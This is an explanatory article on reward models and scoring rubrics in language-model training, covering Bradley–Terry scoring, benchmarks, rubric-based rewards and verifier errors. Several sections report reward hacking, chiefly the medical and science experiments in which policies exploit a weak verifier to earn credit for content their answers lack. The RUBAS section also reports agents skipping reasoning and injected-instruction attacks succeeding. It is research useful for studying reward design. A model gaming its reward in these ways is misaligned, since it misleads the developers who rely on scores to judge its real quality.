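# Rubric-agnostic reward models: fixed scoring rubrics, their limits, and reward models that generalise

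## Reward models, rubrics and the meaning of rubric-agnostic

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use it late in training, once the language model can already write fluent text, to push it towards answers that people would rate highly. The language model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, so its behaviour depends heavily on the standard behind the scores. That standard can be a written list of criteria, called a rubric, which the developers settle before training starts. It can also exist only in the reward model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with no written criteria. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses "rubric-agnostic" for another arrangement, in which the reward model takes a rubric as part of its input and scores the answer against whatever criteria the user has supplied.

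### How a reward model steers training

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. In one round of training the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model gives each answer a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Then the round repeats with new prompts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the typical objective as

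$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r(x,y)$ its score and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The last term is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. It makes it harder for the policy to wander off into strange text that happens to score well.

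The scores have to come from somewhere. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators look at a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Developers then copy a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train the copy on those pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the formula behind most such models, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison:

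$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Training minimises the average of $\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$ over the pairs. This loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score increases relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Adding a hundred to every score would leave these probabilities the same, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own, and scores from different reward models cannot be compared. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper about a software library for looking inside reward models, reports typical gaps between better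 and worse answers of 4 to 10 units for the Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pairwise labels also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same training label as two rated 2 and 3. A single score also gives no reasons, so it doesn't show whether a reward model has learned to favour longer answers, which is a common fault.

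Some methods change parts of this recipe. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. The ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability serves as an implicit reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward but compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, so it needs no extra network to estimate the expected score. A language-model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers, can provide a verdict in place of the Bradley–Terry score.

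### What an accuracy figure measures

Papers on reward models mostly report one kind of result: accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. Each pair has a label for the better answer, and

$$\text{Accuracy}=\text{share of pairs in which } r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})>r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$$

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first such benchmark for language-model rewards. Its pairs of answers cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. In each pair, one answer is better for a reason someone can check, such as correct code against the same code with a bug. Random guessing would score 50%. Published averages aren't always comparable, because some papers average the four main sections and others add a fifth, made of older preference test sets, at half weight. ArmoRM averages 89.0 with the fifth section and 90.8 without it.

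*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test. Many earlier benchmarks paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* mostly uses the same model, GPT-4o, to write both answers, with a subtle error in the wrong one. In its opening example, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

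To separate content from style, Liu and colleagues produced each right and wrong answer in three forms: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Accuracy is called "easy" when the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In 2024 a leading model of the Skywork family had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Models have improved since then, and Anugraha and colleagues measured 78.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge.

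A reward model's accuracy on one benchmark does not carry over to another. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to pick the one right answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. High accuracy also does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench score correlates negatively with the quality of the policy after training. Malik and colleagues found that policies can be much worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, whatever the reward model's benchmark score.

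RewardBench and RM-Bench fix the label of each pair before any rubric is applied, so accuracy on them measures agreement with those labels. A reward model could ignore the user's rubric and still score well if its own quality criteria matched the benchmark's.

### Where the standard is, and when someone can change it

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric by four properties of its criteria: they are stated in words, their relations to each other are explicit, each can be judged separately, and different evaluators can check them and reach the same result. For the question about the cat, a rubric might give three points for naming superposition, subtract two for a false statement about physics, and add one for keeping to a single sentence. Applied properly, it would rank the short correct answer above the long wrong one and leave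 a record of why.

Two questions sort reward models by their relation to such a text. Where is the standard? And when can someone change it?

A fixed rubric is a written standard that developers can change only before training begins. A rubric-free reward model holds its standard in its parameters, where nobody can read it, and changing it means collecting new data and retraining the model. A rubric-agnostic reward model receives its standard as text along with each answer it scores, so the user can change the standard from one call to the next without changing the parameters.

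| Case | Where the standard is | When someone can change it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model (Bradley–Terry) | In the parameters | Only by retraining | Rubric-free |
| ArmoRM | In the parameters, under 19 named objectives | Only by retraining | Mixed: a fixed list, but no written criteria at use |
| A constitution for all prompts | In one written text | Before training | Fixed rubric |
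| A rubric for each prompt, written in advance | In one written text per prompt | Before training | Fixed rubric |
| R3 | In the rubric supplied with the answer | At every use | Rubric-agnostic |

ArmoRM is the one row that is hard to classify. Wang and colleagues froze a Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and added a layer, trained on ratings from eight datasets, that predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network, the gating network, takes the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to one, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Most of the ratings correlated with length, so Wang and colleagues also subtract from each one just enough of the verbosity rating to cancel the correlation. The final score is the weighted sum. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0,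 compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on, and came within a fraction of a point of a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, but its list of objectives is fixed, so a user can't add a criterion such as suitability for ten-year-olds. In this respect it resembles a fixed rubric. However, the model isn't given a written definition of "honesty" when it scores an answer. It relies on what the added layer learned from the ratings. Some of those ratings were based on written rubrics (the UltraFeedback dataset has score descriptions for each objective), but the model doesn't use that text when scoring. Evidence about ArmoRM is therefore evidence about fixed dimensions and shouldn't be counted for or against written rubrics.

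A rubric-agnostic reward model can still be used with a fixed rubric. "Rubric-agnostic" describes what the model can accept, while "fixed" describes how developers treat the rubric during a training run. For example, a developer could give R3 the same criteria for every answer throughout training. Any weakness that came from never revising those criteria would still be there.

### Agnostic about which rubric

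The term "rubric-agnostic" can be misread as "without rubrics", and the R3 paper itself sometimes describes its model that way. In their introduction, Anugraha and colleagues say that the term refers to "agnosticism toward the choice of criteria, not the absence of rubrics". They contrast R3 with ArmoRM, whose dimensions they describe as fixed at training time, and with scalar models, whose criteria are implicit and opaque. But in their related-work section they write that R3 "eliminates the need for external rubrics", and a paragraph later they call its reward formulation "rubric-free".

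Both descriptions cannot be right, and the formal definition in the same paper decides between them. It gives the model as a function

$$f(t,i,a,r)=(e,s)$$

which takes a task instruction $t$, an input $i$, one or more answers $a$ and a rubric $r$, and returns an explanation $e$ and a score $s$. The rubric is one of the four inputs. There is a charitable reading of the other passage. Anugraha and colleagues allow a language model to write the rubric, and the evaluators they criticise there depend on rubrics that people wrote with much labour, so "external" may have meant "handwritten". Even so, a rubric that a machine wrote is still a rubric.

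One way to tell a rubric-agnostic model from a rubric-free one is to have it compare the same two answers twice, once with a rubric that rewards brevity and once with a rubric that rewards detail. A working rubric-agnostic model will sometimes reverse its ranking, whereas a rubric-free model cannot because it does not use the rubric. A good result for a rubric-free model is therefore not evidence of whether another model can follow an unfamiliar rubric, and the reverse is also true. From here on, "rubric-agnostic" means, as in R3's introduction, able to apply any rubric supplied at the time of use, and "rubric-free" means using no written criteria at all.

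### Two senses of "fixed"

People call a rubric fixed if it is the same for every prompt, or if it stays unchanged while the policy trains. A team that writes a separate checklist for each of ten thousand medical questions and then freezes them all has rubrics that vary across prompts but not over time. Another team might use one page of principles for every prompt but rewrite it halfway through training, so that its rubric varies only over time. The objection that no single list suits both a poem and a proof applies only to the team with the single page. The objection that a policy will eventually learn to exploit criteria that never change applies to the ten thousand checklists as much as it would to a single frozen page of principles.

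Shan and Shao's notation helps with the first of these senses. They treat a constitution, a set of general principles written for all inputs, as a prior $P(\mathcal{R})$, which is a distribution over evaluation criteria before anyone has seen the prompt. A rubric for a particular prompt $x$ is drawn from the distribution conditional on that prompt, $\mathcal{R}_x \sim P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$. A principle such as "be accurate" belongs to the prior, and for the question about the cat it becomes "names superposition, not entanglement". Rubrics for a whole field, such as law or medicine, fall in between. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, is the limiting case in which the prompt changes nothing and all the probability is on one constitution. Most systems that write a rubric for each prompt produce only one version of it, which Shan and Shao call a point estimate.

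On this view a constitution and a checklist are the same kind of object at different levels of detail, which seems right. The framework is less good at describing change over time. Shan and Shao arrange methods along one line, from fixed principles through rubrics for single prompts to "self-evolving" rubrics, which change during training. The first step along that line makes rubrics specific to a prompt, and the second lets them change over time. A per-prompt rubric therefore looks like a step towards an evolving one, although it may be just as fixed as a constitution. Shan and Shao do warn that the Bayesian language is an organising device, that most of the systems they survey lack the explicit probabilities it would need, and that the field's terminology has not settled.

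One system that changes its rubrics is Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Its rubric generator writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone. A judge then takes the prompt, the rubric and two answers and predicts which answer people preferred. The reward during training is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The rubric can differ between prompts, and because the generator is also being trained, the rubric for a given prompt can change over time.

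In the definitions used here, a fixed rubric is one that developers settle before training and leave unchanged, whether it covers all prompts or only one. This definition concerns the rubric's wording. Shan and Shao argue that a criterion's effective meaning can change while its text stays the same, which they call "semantic drift". For example, "factual accuracy" separates answers differently once the policy rarely makes errors. A policy may also learn to meet the letter of a criterion but miss its point, and if the judge is also learning, the same criterion can produce different scores. To measure drift, they propose having the evaluator rescore a frozen set of answers at intervals. Drift is then one minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure for this purpose. In their main example, from a system called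 EvoLM, a criterion changed from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to one that names the correct answer, 144. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the text changed too. It is an example of an evolving rubric, and it leaves open how far the meaning of a fixed one moves.

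## How a fixed rubric becomes a training reward

Training a policy on a fixed rubric requires turning the rubric's text into a numerical reward. First, a person or a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight. The policy then answers the prompt, and a verifier (a language model) marks each criterion as met or not met. A formula turns the marks into a score, which the training algorithm, usually GRPO, uses to update the policy.

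### From marks to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers faults as well as merits. A criterion with a positive weight describes something the answer should do, and one with a negative weight describes something it should not do. If $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier finds that criterion $k$ holds for the answer and 0 when it does not, the reward is

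$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The formula adds up the absolute weights of the merits an answer has and the faults it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the absolute weights. The score is always between 0 and 1, so a prompt with thirty criteria is on the same scale as a prompt with four.

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is long and covers everything in the rubric, but it gives a false dose.

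| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 3 | Met | Met |
| Offers an alternative painkiller | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Tells the user to stop the prescription | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Score | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

No criterion mentions doses, so the error doesn't lower B's score, and training pushes the policy towards answers like B. Someone who notices this can add a fifth criterion, "states a false dose", with a weight of −6. The weights now total 18. A scores 16/18 = 0.89 and B scores 12/18 = 0.67, so training pushes the policy towards answers like A.

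A's score rose although A did not change. A blank answer would score 8/18 = 0.44 under the new rubric, just for the faults it avoids. This does little harm in GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but very different answers can get the same score under different rubrics.

The new criterion helps only if the verifier can recognise a false dose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible verifiers with the majority vote of three frontier models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it marked criteria as met when the majority had marked them as unmet.

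Faults may be especially hard to mark. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy with positive weights only and another with penalties added. Both were tested on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, where a language model marks answers against physician-written criteria. The policy trained with penalties scored 63.2, and the other scored 66.2. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the verifier's low accuracy when it marks negative criteria, and they left penalties out of their main experiments. Their result casts some doubt on adding a penalty to the ibuprofen rubric, which had seemed the obvious fix.

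A judge can give partial marks for a criterion. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that searches the web and writes research reports, the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Li and colleagues use a simple program instead of a language model to check things like word counts.

### From one constitution to a rubric for each prompt

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A language model chose between two answers using a written principle, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and used it to score the policy's answers. The principles therefore affected the reward only through the labels, and a score did not show which principle had influenced it.

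OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, tied the score more directly to the written standard. Researchers wrote short statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to an ordinary reward model's score. The rules concerned safety and varied by type of request, not by individual prompt.

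In 2025 several groups began writing a separate rubric for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

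Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of scoring an answer. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted marks. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall without using the weighted sum, but its score doesn't show which criteria an answer met.

The July 2025 abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 28% over Likert scoring on HealthBench-1k, a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts. In Likert scoring, the judge gives a single rating without a rubric. A later version reports up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The GPQA gain is smaller but in one way more convincing, because GPQA has an answer key, whereas HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring both there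 and in training.

Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 other HealthBench prompts and tested them on HealthBench-1k:

| How the judge scored answers in training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

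In the top row the judge sees the reference answer, and in the bottom row the model that writes the rubric sees it. A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points and a rubric alone adds 8.1. The paper says even its weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. A developer who already has good reference answers can expect to gain about four points by turning them into rubrics, rather than the twelve points between the two corners of the table. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, about the same as the best machine-written ones.

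The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect. In a further test, the full rubrics gave 37.2%, and removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls changed nothing. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single list of generic criteria for all prompts, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than the rubrics for individual prompts.

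One of the paper's examples shows how machine-written criteria can go wrong. A chemistry question asks about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is one sentence long and doesn't mention them. But the rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers could change solubility, compared with 5 for getting the main answer right. An answer that pointed out the mistake in the question could lose those 4 points.

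*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies prompt-specific rubrics to ordinary requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. It also scored every answer on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. They added an item to every checklist about keeping to the request and matching its tone, because early policies had sometimes written an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

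The weighted scores determined which of two answers was "chosen" and which "rejected", and DPO trained the policy on these pairs rather than using the scores directly as a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks, and its score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, chose the pairs instead, both raised the InFoBench score but lowered the average on IFEval, another test of instruction following, from 77.3 to 76.0. Checklists raised it to 78.6. However, on one of the five benchmarks, AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, Skywork beat checklists by a large margin despite having no written criteria. Checklists gave steadier gains, but the title's claim that they are better than reward models is too strong.

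### Telling excellent answers from good ones

If every answer to a prompt meets every criterion, they all get the same score and GRPO learns nothing from them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the worst place for a reward to fail, because mistakes in scoring the best answers lead to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

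Their argument starts from the usual training objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy that maximises it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the reference policy's answers has an even spread between 0 and 1. The reward may put the answers in the wrong order, but its values have the same even spread. If $f$ turns true quality into reward, the trained policy's average true quality is

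$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

Here $u$ is a reward value and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it. The exponential favours high rewards so strongly that, with $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of answers by reward gets about 63% of the total weight. If those answers are really the worst ones, the policy learns to write bad answers. A reward that only confuses bad answers with mediocre ones does little harm. Under these assumptions the distance from the reference policy depends only on $\beta$, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

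The reference policy rarely writes excellent answers, so there are few examples to show what makes an answer excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore use answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, then compares two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria that distinguish them. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. The fullest version of the method repeats this step with the two top-scoring answers from a varied pool of 16. The rubric is still fixed, because all of these changes are made before training.

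The refined rubrics produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. Refining the rubrics raised the trained policy's win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical prompts and from 37.2% to 49.6% on financial prompts. Training the policy to imitate a stronger model's answers won 25.8% on the medical prompts, so the method beat imitation there only with refined rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. This was a deliberate choice to prevent a mismatch between the two, but it favours the method. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

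The refined rubrics still have a lot of room for improvement in comparing strong answers. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubrics refined on varied answers agreed 47.9% of the time, with ties counted as errors. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics soon peaked and then got worse. Policies trained with the refined rubrics also got worse, but much later.

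Li and colleagues use a similar idea on a larger scale in RubricHub, which contains about 110,000 prompts with rubrics written by language models. Several models propose criteria while looking at a sample answer, and their proposals are then merged. The last step uses two very good answers to add criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "is the code correct?" might become a question about edge cases and running time. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average.

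With these rubrics, and some initial training on GPT-5.1's best answers, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with GPT-5's published score of 67.2. Li and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning separately for each field, so this compares a medical specialist with a general model, on a test that uses rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, their model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

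About 38 of the 43 points gained on HealthBench came with the simplest rubrics. The model scored 22.8 before any of this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 60.9 with rubrics that GPT-5.1 had written in a single step, and to 66.2 with rubrics from the full procedure, so refinement is still worth having.

### Which developers use rubric rewards

Rubric rewards are also used to train general-purpose models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, describes a set of rubrics called RubriX for writing, translation, emotional dialogue and other tasks without a single right answer. Its dimensions include clarity, creativity and emotional resonance. The policy writes several answers, and a reward model, guided by the rubrics, compares each answer with every other. An answer's reward comes from its results in these comparisons, not from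 a sum of marks as in the ibuprofen checklist. The report's account of RubriX gives no figure for how much the rubrics contributed.

Other developers also train models with rubrics, though their methods differ. Zhang and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among models trained with rubric rewards, and describe a process in which the model critiques answers and weighs the criteria against its own priors. Li and colleagues count Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, as rubric-based. *DR Tulu* also uses rubric rewards, but its rubrics change during training. Staff at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, worked on the papers by Gunjal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues. The company has a commercial interest in rubrics, though the paper by Mahmoud and colleagues is largely about how they fail.

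*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to make agents safer. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web search or a file system, so it can do harm without writing anything harmful. RUBAS scores the whole sequence of actions on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, what it told the user, and whether it was helpful. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each task before training. A criterion might require a call to a particular tool, which a program can check exactly. A language model is needed only to judge whether the agent refused a request.

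For each of its four dimensions, RUBAS takes the weighted share of criteria met, $p$, and converts it to $2p-1$, which runs from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is a weighted average of these four scores. An unfinished attempt gets −0.5 no matter which criteria it met. Loye and colleagues also subtract 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning, because a policy could learn to skip reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

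Risk here is the average rate of unsafe behaviour on four benchmarks. Training with RUBAS lowered it from 52.7% to 15.9% for Qwen3-8B, while a simpler reward built from a few rules about refusing and using safe tools lowered it to 24.2%. With RUBAS, the model's score for ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7 to 79.5. On the larger Qwen3-14B the advantage almost disappeared, with risk at 24.8% for RUBAS and 26.4% for the simple rules. On the benchmark where an attacker puts malicious instructions into the prompt, 78% of attacks on that model still succeeded. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash support detailed criteria more strongly. Training with the simple rules left it unable to use tools, while RUBAS lowered its risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved its tool use.

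### The case for fixed rubrics

The best reason to use a fixed rubric is that most questions have no answer key. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a policy for matching a known answer or passing tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is the same as using a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. The question about ibuprofen has no single correct reply, but a pharmacist can list what a good reply should contain, and a verifier can look for each item. Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key. Chen and colleagues describe work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

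Written criteria also make small judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes score practitioner-approved answers and altered versions of them. Access to the rubric improved every judge's accuracy, and the smallest judges gained most. A preference model may need a lot of data to learn the same distinctions. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from stronger models did not make a Bradley–Terry model better at guiding the policy, although they acknowledge that others have succeeded with much larger datasets.

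*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and 81 of the prompts were kept for testing. After training, the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average answer became a third shorter, so rubric rewards don't always favour long answers like B. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints.

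Finally, people can read and correct a rubric. If a scalar preference model favoured answer B, its developers would have to guess why and then retrain it. A pharmacist who reads the rubric's four criteria can see that none of them covers doses. The text alone doesn't show how reliably the verifier will apply the criteria, but the developers can add the missing one before the next training run. If the policy then stops mentioning doses, they can change the −6 to −3 and try again.

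## Whether fixed rubrics limit alignment

Adding a missing criterion to a rubric only helps with faults that someone has already noticed. The argument that fixed rubrics limit alignment starts from this point and has four steps:

1. A rubric lists only part of what makes an answer good.
2. Training raises whatever the rubric lists.
3. Qualities missing from the rubric can get worse as a result.
4. Nobody can complete the list before training begins.

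If all four steps hold, a fixed rubric can limit alignment in two ways. It can cap improvement, because a policy that meets every criterion has nothing left to learn from the reward. It can also distort the policy, making its answers worse in ways no criterion covers. Distortion occurs only when the easiest way to earn marks damages a quality that earns none. Brevity is an obvious candidate, since every fact a policy adds to earn a mark makes the answer longer.

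Any rubric for open-ended questions seems bound to be partial, although developers can make one formally complete by adding a catch-all criterion. Some of the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied include a criterion against any medically incorrect statement, which covers every false medical claim, even those nobody has thought of. Because this criterion doesn't specify which errors to look for, the verifier needs its own medical knowledge to apply it, and part of the standard moves from the rubric's text to the verifier.

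### An experiment with two verifiers

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed test of the rest of the argument. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones, with rubrics from RubricHub. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also scored the policy's answers during training, but its scores did not affect the reward.

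This design distinguishes verifier errors from gaps in the rubric. If the panel and the verifier disagree while using the same rubric, the verifier is probably wrong. If the panel's models prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric may be incomplete.

### Errors by the verifier

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

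$$\text{Exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of 300 test prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members say the criterion is not met. The measure is cautious because one dissenting panel member makes $J$ zero.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
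| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the policy was newly earning credit for was missing from its answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

Training with the weak verifier still improved the policy somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports this loss as a quarter of the earlier gain, but its figures give about a fifth. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

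The more than 53,000 wrong credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, the answer was on topic but did not make the required claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in almost the same proportions.

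*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for unearned credit more directly. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify that credit, leaving general remarks in place. When judging the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

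Some of the credits that Mahmoud and colleagues count as wrong may be the panel's mistakes. They scored all the models against medical experts, averaging performance on "met" and "not met" labels. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel is no better than the strong verifier on this measure, so the 15–21% could include a lot of legitimate disagreement. But the same panel marked both medical runs and found a steep rise in only one, which is hard to explain without real exploitation of the weak verifier.

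The first fix is therefore to use a stronger verifier, though GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini. Fan and Yoon instead have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. When they removed these checks and a related limit on the whole answer's reward, a policy based on Qwen3-4B dropped 1.22 points from its score of 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts.

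Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a program instead of a judge to score some criteria for answers to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a position, a language model copies the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model sees neither the correct value, which it might supply by mistake, nor the image, which it might use to answer the question itself. For criteria that no program can check, the same model acts as an ordinary judge.

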